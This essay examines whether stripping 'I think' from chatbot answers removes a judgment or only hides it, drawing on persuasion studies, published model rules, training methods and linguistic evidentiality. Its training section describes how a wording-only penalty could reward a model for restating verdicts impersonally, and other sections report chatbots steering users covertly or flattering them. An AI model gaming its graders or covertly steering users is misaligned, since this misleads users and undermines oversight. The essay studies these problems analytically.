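# Does Banning First-Person Judgment Language in AI Outputs Hide Judgment or Remove It?

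## What counts as hiding a judgment and what counts as removing it

People often ask AI chatbots questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as which car to buy or whether a poem is good. Some rules and filters stop a chatbot from presenting its answer as its own opinion. The chatbot might then write "X is better" or "X is widely preferred" instead of "I think X is better". Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether this change reduces the judgment's effect on readers or only makes the judgment harder to notice.

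A judgment here means a verdict that depends on weighing or valuing as well as checking facts. Suppose a user has two job offers, one in Leeds and one in Bristol, and asks a chatbot which to take. It answers, "I think the Leeds job is the better choice." Anyone can check from the offer letters that Leeds pays more, but whether it is the better job depends on how much the user cares about pay. Requests like this are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers.

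Here are four ways to rewrite the answer without "I think":

- "The Leeds job is the better choice."
- "The Leeds job is widely considered the better choice."
- "The stronger offer, Leeds, also pays £3,000 more."
- "Leeds pays £3,000 more and has the shorter commute. Bristol gives five more days of holiday and a permanent contract, where the Leeds contract runs for two years."

Only the last of these drops the verdict. "The Leeds job is the better choice" states the same verdict with no marker of source, doubt or opinion. The "widely considered" version keeps the verdict and adds a claim about other people, which is almost certainly false here, since hardly anyone else has compared these two letters. "The stronger offer, Leeds" hides the verdict better, because the sentence asserts only the £3,000 and presupposes the verdict, so a user who replies "that's not true" seems to be arguing about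 the salary.

The comparison shows which offer is better on each criterion and leaves the weighing to the user. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which a system presents competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes related tests of whether a model declines to make a major life decision for the user, such as quitting a job. In early trials the models declined so consistently that the designers added arguments to each test for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress.

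When Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 participants to make chatbot outputs sound less human for *Dehumanizing Machines*, the participants produced several of these rewrites unprompted. One deleted "I agree that" from a sentence calling Taylor Swift one of the greatest pop artists, which left a bare assertion. Another changed "My favorite movie is" to "An iconic movie is". Some participants attributed the view to others ("Some historians would argue"), and some cut the advice altogether. The researchers did not measure whether any of this changed what readers believed, so the edits show only how easily a judgment can remain after the first-person wording is removed.

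Something similar happens at scale when AI search tools summarise what people have written. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares Reddit comments with the answers that Reddit's AI search tool builds from them. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments and 0.06% in the answers. The selection of comments had already reduced the personal voice, and the tool then rewrote much of what remained without the first person. The voices removed were those of human commenters, though, rather than a chatbot giving its own verdict.

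### Influence, recognition and a worked test

Influence is how much a text changes readers' beliefs or choices from what they would be without it. Recognition is how often readers notice that a text contains a judgment. A rewrite can change one without changing the other, so a test of the question must measure both.

In an invented example, three groups of 100 people read the same two job offers. The first group gets no advice, and 50 of them choose Leeds. The second also reads "I think the Leeds job is the better choice", and 65 choose Leeds. The third reads an impersonal version, which gives the same verdict without mentioning the speaker, and 65 again choose Leeds. When researchers ask the two advised groups whether the text contained a judgment, 90 people in the "I think" group say yes, compared with 45 in the impersonal group. The impersonal version has hidden the judgment rather than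 removed it, because it still moves 15 readers in 100 but half as many people notice it.

The 50, the 65 after "I think" and the recognition figure of 90 for that wording now stay fixed, while the numbers for the impersonal version change one at a time.

| Choose Leeds after the impersonal version | Notice a judgment in it | What the rewrite did |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | Hid the judgment |
| 50 | 45 | Removed its influence |
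| 57 | 45 | Weakened its influence |
| 72 | 45 | Strengthened its influence |
| 65 | 90 | Nothing measurable |

A judgment counts as "removed" if its influence on readers falls to the no-advice level, whatever remains on the page. Banning first-person language could instead strengthen that influence, because some readers may treat "I think" as a sign of doubt, or as one opinion among many, and discount the judgment. Without the phrase, they would stop discounting it.

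The no-advice group is easy to leave out, but the result is ambiguous without it. Suppose a study reports only that 65 readers chose Leeds after "I think" and 57 after the impersonal version. The rewrite roughly halved the advice's influence if 50 readers would have chosen Leeds without advice, but removed it entirely if 57 would have. Anthropic has the same problem with real conversations and says that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

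The comparison also needs large groups. With 100 readers per group, the gap between two groups has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the rewrite could have removed most of the 15-point influence even if both groups had counts of 65. With 1,000 readers per group, the margin is about 4 points, and finding no difference would be some evidence that most of the influence remained.

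A real result can fit more than one row of the table. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 eBook readers picked a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored", so random picks would be sponsored 20% of the time. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to push those titles, 61.2% of participants chose one, and 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When they also told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored title and 14.6% noticed bias. The instruction to conceal therefore both weakened the chatbot's influence and hid it, halving the influence measured from the 20% baseline and cutting the share who noticed bias by about a third. But that instruction could have changed anything in the conversation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dropping "I think". It also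 measured whether participants noticed bias, which is narrower than noticing a judgment.

Salvi and colleagues also guarded against lucky guesses by asking which products the system had favoured. Accuracy was 80.1% among people who reported bias from the openly persuasive chatbot, but 24.4%, close to chance, among those who reported it in an ordinary search interface that merely ranked sponsored books higher. The job-offer test needs a similar check. If 40 readers in a hundred claimed to find a verdict in the plain comparison, a recognition score of 45 for the impersonal version would mostly reflect false positives.

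### Measures that can mislead

People's ratings of how convincing they found advice are a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after chatting with an AI, another person or nobody. They rated the AI's advice about nine-tenths of a standard deviation more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without any. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the evidence that AI advice had no effect was weak. Using the ratings to measure influence would have suggested a large difference between the two advisors, which the donations did not show.

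Averages can also miss the effect of advice, since it can push some people up and others down. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, in which chatting with an AI brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Such movement can leave the overall average unchanged. The job example avoids this problem only because every reader who gets a verdict gets the same one.

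For numerical questions, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the recommended one, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who guesses that a fair salary is £40,000, hears £50,000 from a chatbot and settles on £44,000 has a weight of 0.4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports averages of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in forecasting tasks. It sets negative values to zero, so a person who moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it. This scoring could miss the effect of a rewrite that mainly stops readers from moving away from the advice.

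### Whether noticing changes anything

Hiding a judgment has little effect on what readers conclude if those who notice it are swayed as much as those who don't. Some evidence suggests they are. Eder et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that participants could tell when an AI was tailoring its case to their circumstances and acknowledged its influence, but were swayed anyway. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed warnings about an AI's tendency to flatter users changed how people saw the system but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

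*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides a counterexample, in which disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Participants saw a highlighted box saying that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and naming the position it would push, with the full instructions underneath. "I think" carries far less information, but it may still be enough for a reader who already knows what to allow for. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users do make such allowances. People who expect an AI to side with them discount its agreement, and only flattery beyond what they are used to distorts their choices. Under this model, an unmarked judgment is a problem mainly for readers who do not expect one.

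Here, how hidden a judgment is depends only on how many readers fail to notice it, whatever anyone intended. Hiding a judgment in this sense is not the same as manipulating someone. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence on decisions, but *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk) objects that manipulation is sometimes overt.

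### Opinion, doubt and plain self-reference

A ban on "I" can affect three kinds of sentence. In "I think the Leeds job is better", the chatbot states an opinion. In "I'm not sure the Bristol contract is really permanent", it states a doubt. In "Here is what I found about the two employers", the "I" only refers to the chatbot, and the reader loses nothing of substance if it is deleted.

Deleting the doubt creates a risk that the reader will rely on a permanent contract that nobody has confirmed. Cheng and colleagues list removing opinions, uncertainty, advice and self-reference as separate interventions. Their participants tended to remove doubt from statements that looked factual and add it to statements that looked subjective. One participant replaced a string of hesitant guesses about dog breeds ("Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua.") with a flat statement that all of them were very popular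 pets in the UK. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025), a catalogue of 19 kinds of human-like expression, notes that stated doubt can alert users to possible errors but also make the system seem a good judge of its own limits.

"I think" can do two of these jobs at once, marking a verdict as the speaker's own and softening it. If 72 readers chose Leeds after the bare assertion and 65 after "I think", the difference might come from the missing speaker or the missing doubt. A study could separate the two by adding a third version, "The Leeds job is probably the better choice", which keeps the doubt but drops the speaker. An experiment that removes every "I" from a chatbot's replies changes all three things together, and in a mostly factual conversation it may test little besides self-reference.

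### Judgments with no opinion word in them

Filters that search for opinion words will miss many implied judgments. *Evaluative Language* treats explicitness as a matter of degree, and White (2009) uses a *Daily Mail* article to show how a journalist can convey approval or disapproval through implication and association, without evaluating anything explicitly. The chatbot could do the same when it compares the two job offers. It could leave out the contract length, so that Leeds wins two criteria to one. It could also put the salary first, or write that Bristol pays "only" £3,000 less.

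This kind of selection is routine. Conlon and Schwardmann found their AI 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's initial leaning than when it opposed it. Models also shift emphasis when asked only to summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models changed the framing of a source, measured by its positive or negative tone, in 21.86% of cases, and gave too much weight to its opening in 5.94%. Neither figure measures how much readers' views changed as a result.

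Order alone seems to have little effect. When Salvi and colleagues had the chatbot show sponsored books first and describe them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4% in the search interface. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments in which emphasis had a larger effect. In these, 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that fitted their stated preferences equally well. Choices were about the same whether the explanation plainly named a product's green credentials or left them out. Spelling out the benefit raised the share of sustainable choices to 69%, and mentioning what other buyers do raised it to 67%. The second result is a reason to be wary of "widely considered" as a neutral rewrite.

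A comparison can also change people's choices for good reasons. If 58 in 100 readers chose Leeds after reading it, against 50 in 100 without it, some of the extra eight may have overlooked the commute in the offer letters and noticed it only in the comparison, and others may have gone along with the chatbot's choice of what to mention.

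## Rules that stop models stating opinions as their own, and the reasons for them

Most published rules for chatbots restrict opinions on certain subjects, chiefly politics and morals, and let the chatbot call itself "I". Few ban the words "I think". A rule against giving a verdict can remove the judgment from an answer, but a chatbot can comply with a rule that covers only wording by dropping "I think" and stating the same judgment.

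### OpenAI and Anthropic on contested subjects

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. On factual questions, a model should follow the best evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views "without taking a stance". It should, however, plainly condemn genocide and slavery. On sensitive topics, it should also avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. Users and developers can change these defaults, within limits.

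OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample answers and labels each one compliant or a violation. When a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the compliant answer gives advantages and drawbacks of both. The violation says that adoption "is often considered the better choice" and gives three reasons. That sentence contains no "I", so dropping the first person does not make a verdict acceptable to OpenAI. In its note, OpenAI objects to the "overly moralistic tone" because it might alienate people with valid reasons to choose a breeder. OpenAI does not object that the answer leaves out who considers adoption better.

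A compliant answer can also use the first person. If a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model may reply that it has no opinions on the subject, or that it believes "it's a complex topic", and then give both sides. In the same document, OpenAI recommends "I think" and "I believe" for a best guess that has a decent chance of being wrong. A filter that deleted every "I think" from ChatGPT's answers would therefore delete warnings that OpenAI wants users to see.

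The rule allows many judgments. For example, OpenAI's approved critique of a user's haiku calls it "unique and evocative". But when a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the approved answer starts "Only you can decide", and "Honestly? Yes." is a violation because it answers the question for the user. The rule might or might not allow a model to recommend one of the Leeds and Bristol jobs, since this is an ordinary request for advice but can also be a big life decision.

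A separate rule forbids a model from steering users toward its own agenda, and OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. As written, the rule therefore restricts even judgments that a model conveys without opinion words. This version of the document dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has updated it twice since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the objectivity section, but both updates include minor edits that the company does not list.

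Anthropic has two layers of rules for its chatbot, Claude. The upper layer is a constitution, which Anthropic uses in training and calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, by learntechmaury, quotes a passage that asks Claude to "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. The word "unsolicited" leaves Claude room to answer when a user asks what it thinks.

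The lower layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the core of it in English, on web pages with translated titles. The July version, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), tells Claude to be wary of giving its own views on live political disputes. Claude may keep those views to itself, though it "needn't deny having opinions". If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude should write the best case that the position's defenders would make, present it as theirs, and end with opposing views.

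Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, adds a passage on politicians and parties. If someone asks for a judgment of a politician, Claude should give the arguments that real critics or supporters make, followed by the strongest arguments on the other side. It should state settled facts plainly and add "no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested". This rule is stricter than July's instruction about sharing personal opinions. The sentence "The senator's plan is the better one" might arguably have complied with the July instruction, since it doesn't present the view as the model's own, but it would be hard to reconcile with the new rule because it gives a verdict.

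The effect of other rules in the same prompts depends on their exact wording. On legal and financial questions, Claude should provide facts "rather than confident recommendations", which could mean giving no recommendations or giving hesitant ones. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that such words sound disingenuous. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeats this ban. It concerns only style, so a model can obey it by changing "Honestly, the Leeds job is better" to "The Leeds job is better", which states the same verdict.

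The models receive more than these published texts. Willison, a software developer who follows changes to Claude's prompts, points out that Anthropic adds unpublished instructions for particular features, such as memory and web search.

OpenAI and Anthropic give several reasons for their rules, and hiding a judgment serves some of them better than others. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy" and says an assistant's aim is to help humanity, "not to shape it". Anthropic also mentions avoiding influence, but adds that sharing a view can seem inappropriate in a public or professional setting. A doctor who says nothing about an election meets that professional standard even if her patients can guess how she votes. Avoiding influence is harder, because if "The Leeds job is better" sways as many people as "I think the Leeds job is better", removing "I think" does nothing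 for users' autonomy and may make it harder for them to protect it.

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to US federal agencies on applying an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The office, which oversees agency spending, requires any large language model that an agency buys to follow two principles, though national security systems are exempt. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

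A partisan verdict that the developer has deliberately built in breaks the rule with or without "I think". But the rule makes an exception for judgments that are "readily accessible" to users, so a developer that wants its model to take a side is safer if it makes that fact easy to discover. Rewording "I think" as a bare assertion would make it harder to discover. Vought does not define "readily accessible", which could mean a label on the answer or a published policy that few users will ever open.

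Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and give users a way to report violations. An agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Agencies may also ask how a model handles matters "subject to individual interpretation", how it scored on bias tests, and whether it has features that make it cite sources, but no model has to attribute an opinion to anyone. The Department of Energy (2026) has since passed on the requirements in its own purchasing guidance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

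### Siri, Sparrow and Wikipedia

Apple's older design advice for Siri, its voice assistant, was to avoid personal pronouns. This came closer to banning the words themselves, but it restricted only wording, so Siri could follow it and still recommend any restaurant. Apple handled opinions separately. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported on leaked internal guidelines that had Siri deflect questions about feminism and stay neutral.

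*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot from the AI company DeepMind, and its 23 rules. One rule told Sparrow not to claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, and others told it not to claim a body or a human life history. The researchers wanted to prevent a machine from passing itself off as a person. Read literally, though, the rule on opinions prohibited "I think the Leeds job is better" but allowed "The Leeds job is better", so Sparrow could omit "I think" and still give the judgment. Sparrow could quote web pages as evidence for factual answers, but the rule on opinions did not require it to name anyone who held them.

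Wikipedia has worked on the same problem for much longer, with human writers. Under its neutrality policy, editors should not state opinions as facts in the encyclopedia's own voice. In the policy's example, an editor can replace "John Doe is the best baseball player" with praise of his skills attributed to named people, or with something readers can check, such as his batting average over particular seasons. The editor should not write "Many people think John Doe is the best baseball player", since a reader would naturally ask who they are and how many, though a survey could justify such a sentence.

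Wikipedia's style guide classes phrases such as "some people say" and "it is widely thought" as "weasel words". Under this standard, "The Leeds job is widely considered the better choice" is no improvement on simply stating that the job is the better choice. OpenAI and Wikipedia would both reject "often considered the better choice" in the answer about dogs, but Wikipedia would reject it because nobody can check it.

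Wikipedia's policy works because its editors aren't supposed to give verdicts of their own and nearly always have published sources to quote. Users often ask chatbots for verdicts that no published source gives, such as which of two job offers to accept. If the chatbot prefers one offer, it can truthfully attribute that opinion only to itself, and the ordinary way to do so in English is to say "I think". A rule that required attribution but banned the first person would force the chatbot either to give no verdict or to refer to itself by another name.

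| Rule | Wording | Verdict | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restricts subjective terms on sensitive topics | Restricts it on most moral and political questions | Required only for subjective terms |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 prompt | Hardly restricts it | Restricts it on contested politics | Arguments belong to "others", who need no names |
| Vought | No restriction | Restricts partisan judgments that developers build in | Not required |
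| Apple's advice for Siri | Restricts pronouns | No restriction | Not required |
| Sparrow | Restricts claims to have opinions | No clear restriction | Not required |
| Wikipedia | Restricts opinions in its own voice | Restricts the editor's own | Required, normally to named sources |

### Enforcing a rule with a prompt

The easiest way to enforce any of these rules is to write it into the system prompt, the text that the chatbot's software places ahead of the user's message. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the instruction affects each choice because it is part of the text the model is continuing. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, so a developer can change the rule in minutes.

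Because an instruction is in place before the model answers, it can change both what the model concludes and how it phrases the conclusion, even if the developer meant to change only one. A model told not to say "I think" might make a bare assertion, or it might write a balanced comparison, because text without "I think" is often a balanced comparison. The instruction to conceal intent that Salvi and colleagues gave their bookselling chatbot had this kind of double effect. Finding out what a given prompt does requires comparing many outputs with and without the instruction.

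### Enforcing it with a training reward

Training can build the same rule into the weights. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a classifier trained on people's judgments, or another language model with the rule in its prompt. After many thousands of questions, the model follows the rule even when its own prompt doesn't include it.

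To train the chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues asked participants to coax it into breaking a particular rule, collected judgments on whether it had, and trained a classifier to estimate the chance that an answer broke the rule. They then rewarded Sparrow for answers that people preferred and penalized it for likely violations. Participants who tried to trick the finished chatbot still got it to break a rule 8% of the time. That figure covers all the rules, so it doesn't show how often Sparrow claimed to have an opinion. The researchers also didn't test whether Sparrow had moved its opinions into impersonal sentences.

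A grader that checks only wording can reward that move. In an invented example, people rate three answers to the job question on a ten-point scale and slightly prefer a clear recommendation to a comparison. One grader then deducts two points for any first-person opinion, while another deducts two points for any verdict, however the model words it.

| Answer | People's rating | After the penalty for "I think" | After the penalty for any verdict |
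|---|---|---|---|
| "I think the Leeds job is better" | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| "The Leeds job is better" | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| A comparison with no verdict | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the wording penalty, the bare assertion scores highest, so training makes it more common. The model learns the easiest way to avoid the penalty while keeping the feature that people liked, though nobody has asked it to hide anything. Under the penalty for any verdict, the comparison scores highest. That penalty is much harder to apply, however, because the grader must recognise "The stronger offer, Leeds, also pays £3,000 more" as a verdict. Training will tend to encourage any verdicts the grader misses.

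Companies publish little about their graders, so it is hard to tell which column describes real models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid implying that one ideology is superior, which sounds like a penalty on content. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, the training rewards answers that the company considers neutral, which can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". That phrase assumes such values are important without using "I". Anthropic also has Claude generate synthetic training data from the constitution, so some of the model's habits come from imitating text that another copy of it wrote based on those rules. OpenAI's political bias evaluation covers opinions that a model presents as its own, lopsided coverage and other faults.

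A model trained to follow a rule may still break it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring the gap. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, and an average over dozens of rules doesn't show how well a model follows any particular rule. Still, a model can evidently be good at presenting several views and less good at not pushing one.

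### Enforcing it by rewriting the answer

A third method edits the model's output without changing the model. A second system replaces any words in the model's draft that break the rule, and the user sees only the edited version. This method is the most likely to hide a judgment, because the draft already contains the judgment and developers usually want editing to preserve a text's meaning. If the draft recommends Leeds, an edited version with the same meaning will also recommend Leeds.

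Automatic rewriting for neutrality predates today's chatbots. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2020), Pryzant and colleagues collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each made up of an original and an editor's more neutral revision. They trained two systems on these pairs. One estimates how likely each word is to be subjective, then uses those estimates to rewrite the sentence. Between these two steps, a person can choose which words to change. The other system rewrites the sentence in one step.

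The training pairs include several kinds of edit. In one, "Go is the deepest game in the world" becomes "Go is one of the deepest games in the world", a weaker judgment that is still not attributed to anyone. In another, an author's books go from "revealing" a vast world conspiracy to "alleging" one. That edit removes a judgment, since "revealing" implies that the conspiracy exists. A third changes a claim that a new downtown "will bring back" something the area had lost into a statement of what "its promoters hope" it will do.

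The edit about the promoters follows Wikipedia's policy, and it is the hardest to automate. A human editor can look up who made the claim, but a system given only one sentence has to guess. A wrong guess creates a false attribution, which is arguably worse than the original unattributed claim. These systems also learned almost nothing about "I think", because encyclopedia articles seldom contain it. They learned to neutralise prose that was already impersonal, which at least confirms that impersonal prose often needs neutralising.

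General-purpose language models can now do this kind of editing from a short instruction. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how well these models apply Wikipedia's standards. The models were poor at spotting biased sentences, with 64% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. They were better at rewriting them, removing 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not. Crowdworkers still tended to rate the AI versions as more neutral than the human ones.

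That last result should worry anyone who plans to judge a filter by how neutral people find its output. The researchers did not measure whether the rewritten sentences influenced readers' opinions any less. A rewriter that makes many small changes could make a text look neutral without changing its conclusion, and readers would still rate the text as more neutral.

### The case against "I"

The best-known critics of first-person chatbots want to restrict more than statements of opinion. In his textbook *Designing the User Interface*, computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advises designers not to use "I" when a computer responds to a person, but to address the user as "you" or state the facts. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, proposed in 2023 banning language models from referring to themselves in the first person. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, has also criticised chatbots that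 talk about themselves as people do.

They argue that "I" suggests a person, because until recently nearly every fluent speaker who used it was one. Users may then trust the chatbot as they would a person, for instance by assuming that it cares what happens to them or would be embarrassed to be wrong. "I" also draws attention away from the company. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" sounds as if the chatbot made the decision, although people at the company chose the policy and trained the model to follow it. "OpenAI has designed this system not to answer such requests" would correctly place the responsibility on the company.

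Experiments are needed to show whether "I" increases trust. But even if all three points are right, they support removing self-reference, which Cheng and colleagues list separately from removing opinions or advice. For example, removing self-reference from "I'd choose Leeds, though I'm not sure the Bristol contract is really permanent" gives "Leeds is the one to choose, though the Bristol contract may not really be permanent", which keeps both the advice and the doubt. Removing the advice instead leaves "I'm not sure the Bristol contract is really permanent", which still contains "I".

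Critics who worry about chatbots seeming human should therefore object to "Here is what I found" about as much as to "I think". Those who worry about influence have no reason to object to "Here is what I found", but they should care about verdicts such as "Leeds is the one to choose". A ban that covers only phrases such as "I think" serves neither group well, because the chatbot still sounds like a person in most of its sentences and may still give verdicts.

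### Who owns an unsigned verdict

An obvious objection to the argument about responsibility is that changing "I think the Leeds job is better" to "The Leeds job is better" may remove the wrong owner, but it leaves the verdict with no stated owner. The user then has less information about where the verdict came from or how far to discount it. If the aim is to make the company answerable, the output also has to name the company.

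Companies may not want a model's opinions attributed to them. OpenAI tells its models that, when a user presses them to pick a side, they should point out that the response doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's views. That is fair, since no one at OpenAI has considered the user's question. But if a company disclaims a verdict and also removes "I" from it, the verdict is no longer presented as anyone's opinion.

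In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer (an outside business that builds on OpenAI's model) instructs the chatbot to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the compliant answer begins "No. Affirmative action is inherently contradictory". OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Adding "I think" would not help much, because it would attribute the developer's opinion to the chatbot. Leaving it out doesn't help either, because the user needs to know about the instruction. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself, but that promise does not extend to other companies' products.

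A chatbot can address both worries by naming the system instead of using the first person. "ChatGPT's answer favours Leeds" doesn't suggest a person, and the reader can still see whose verdict it is. "OpenAI recommends Leeds" would be wrong, for the same reason that OpenAI's disclaimer is fair. Naming the system is clumsy, and it might worsen the problem of trust if readers trust a well-known product name more than "I". Even so, Shneiderman's argument about responsibility supports naming the system much better than it supports a bare assertion.

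### Why developers keep "I"

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both rely on the pronoun "I", though neither company's rules defend it at length. OpenAI wants its models to be open about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, and to express doubt in ordinary conversational language, such as "I'm not sure". "This system has low confidence" also expresses doubt, but it sounds like an error message, which people may skip. Anthropic wants Claude to write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", which is nearly the opposite of what Munger and Shneiderman want. Anthropic also expects Claude to own its mistakes, which is awkward without "I", because a sentence like "A mistake occurred" doesn't say who made the mistake.

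Honesty about opinions is a further reason, and the two companies differ on it. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view without denying that it has one, while OpenAI's approved answers include "I don't have any opinions on that". Whether a language model can hold an opinion in the full sense is disputed, but it can favour one side in what it writes. A reader who has just been told that the chatbot has no opinions has less reason to look for them, and may be less likely to question "often considered the better choice" a few messages later.

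## How grammar shows or omits whose judgment a statement is

In English, almost any statement is grammatical with or without "I think" in front of it. In some other languages, leaving out the source of a statement is a grammatical mistake. Linguists call the grammatical marking of sources evidentiality. *Making a story make sense* (Tosun and Vaid, 2016) reports that about a quarter of the world's languages have it. *Evidentials* (Aikhenvald, 2015) draws on about 700 languages and lists the sources they commonly distinguish: sight, the other senses, inference from visible results, assumption from general knowledge, and other people's reports.

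Tariana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has five markers that show how a speaker knows something. Aikhenvald, in *Tenets of the 'unseen'*, illustrates them with remarks about an uncle and some fried chicken. A speaker who sees him frying it uses one marker, and a speaker who only smells it uses another. The other three are for noticing grease on his hands, for reasoning from the fact that he can afford chicken and looks well fed, and for hearing about it from someone else. Speakers choose carefully, because the wrong marker can lead to accusations of incompetence or even sorcery.

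Turkish has a simpler system, in which speakers choose between two past-tense endings. This pair comes from *The role of external factors on the reactivation of the heritage language*, a study of people who moved back to Turkey from Germany:

| Turkish | Word by word | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| *Çocuk pasta-yı ye-di* | child cake-OBJECT eat-WITNESSED | Saw it happen |
| *Çocuk pasta-yı ye-miş* | child cake-OBJECT eat-NOT.WITNESSED | Heard about it, or inferred it, perhaps from an empty plate |

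Both sentences translate as "The child has eaten the cake". An English speaker can add "apparently" or "reportedly" to keep the difference, but doesn't have to.

### Whom listeners believe

In *Eyes do not lie but words do*, 40 Turkish speakers read statements whose endings either matched or contradicted the speaker's source of information, and they interpreted the mismatches as deceptive. Tosun and Vaid describe an earlier memory experiment in which Turkish speakers were better at recognising sentences they had first seen in the witnessed form. English speakers showed no such difference between first-hand and second-hand statements.

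However, people do not always favour first-hand information. Tosun and Vaid gave Turkish and English speakers pairs of slightly conflicting sentences, for example that Bill apparently disliked his stepsister but reportedly cried when she left for college. Participants wrote a third sentence that made sense of both. They relied more on first-hand information when it came second and described a particular event. But when the first-hand sentence came first and the particular event came second, participants favoured the event, especially if they were Turkish speakers.

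A Bulgarian experiment tested more directly whom people believe. Bulgarian verbs have a plain form and three indirect forms, which mark reports, the speaker's own conclusions and reports the speaker doubts. Aleksova (2019), in *Indirect Evidentials and Degrees of Reliability (on Data from Bulgarian)*, told 171 students a story in which Ivan asks two people where his friends will be the next morning. The two give different answers, each in a different verb form, and the students had to say whom Ivan believed. Each student saw one of six pairs of verb forms, so each result comes from only about 30 people.

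Between 85% and 89% chose the plain form over each indirect form. The reporting and concluding forms were almost level against each other, at 48% and 52%. The doubting form was chosen by 22% over the reporting form and by 37% over the concluding form, but it did about as well as they did against the plain form. Most of the loss of trust therefore seems to come from using any indirect form at all, rather than from how much doubt it expresses.

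Which source people trust can also depend on the question. Fitneva (2001), in *Epistemic marking and reliability judgments*, ran similar tests with Bulgarian children. Asked where someone had gone, 58% of the younger children and 75% of the older ones trusted the reporting form over the concluding form. Asked what someone had done, 54% and 67% trusted the concluding form. Fitneva therefore argues that the forms mark the source of information and not the speaker's confidence. Aleksova objects that the concluding form in these tests looks the same as the ordinary Bulgarian for "has gone", so the children may not have understood it as a conclusion.

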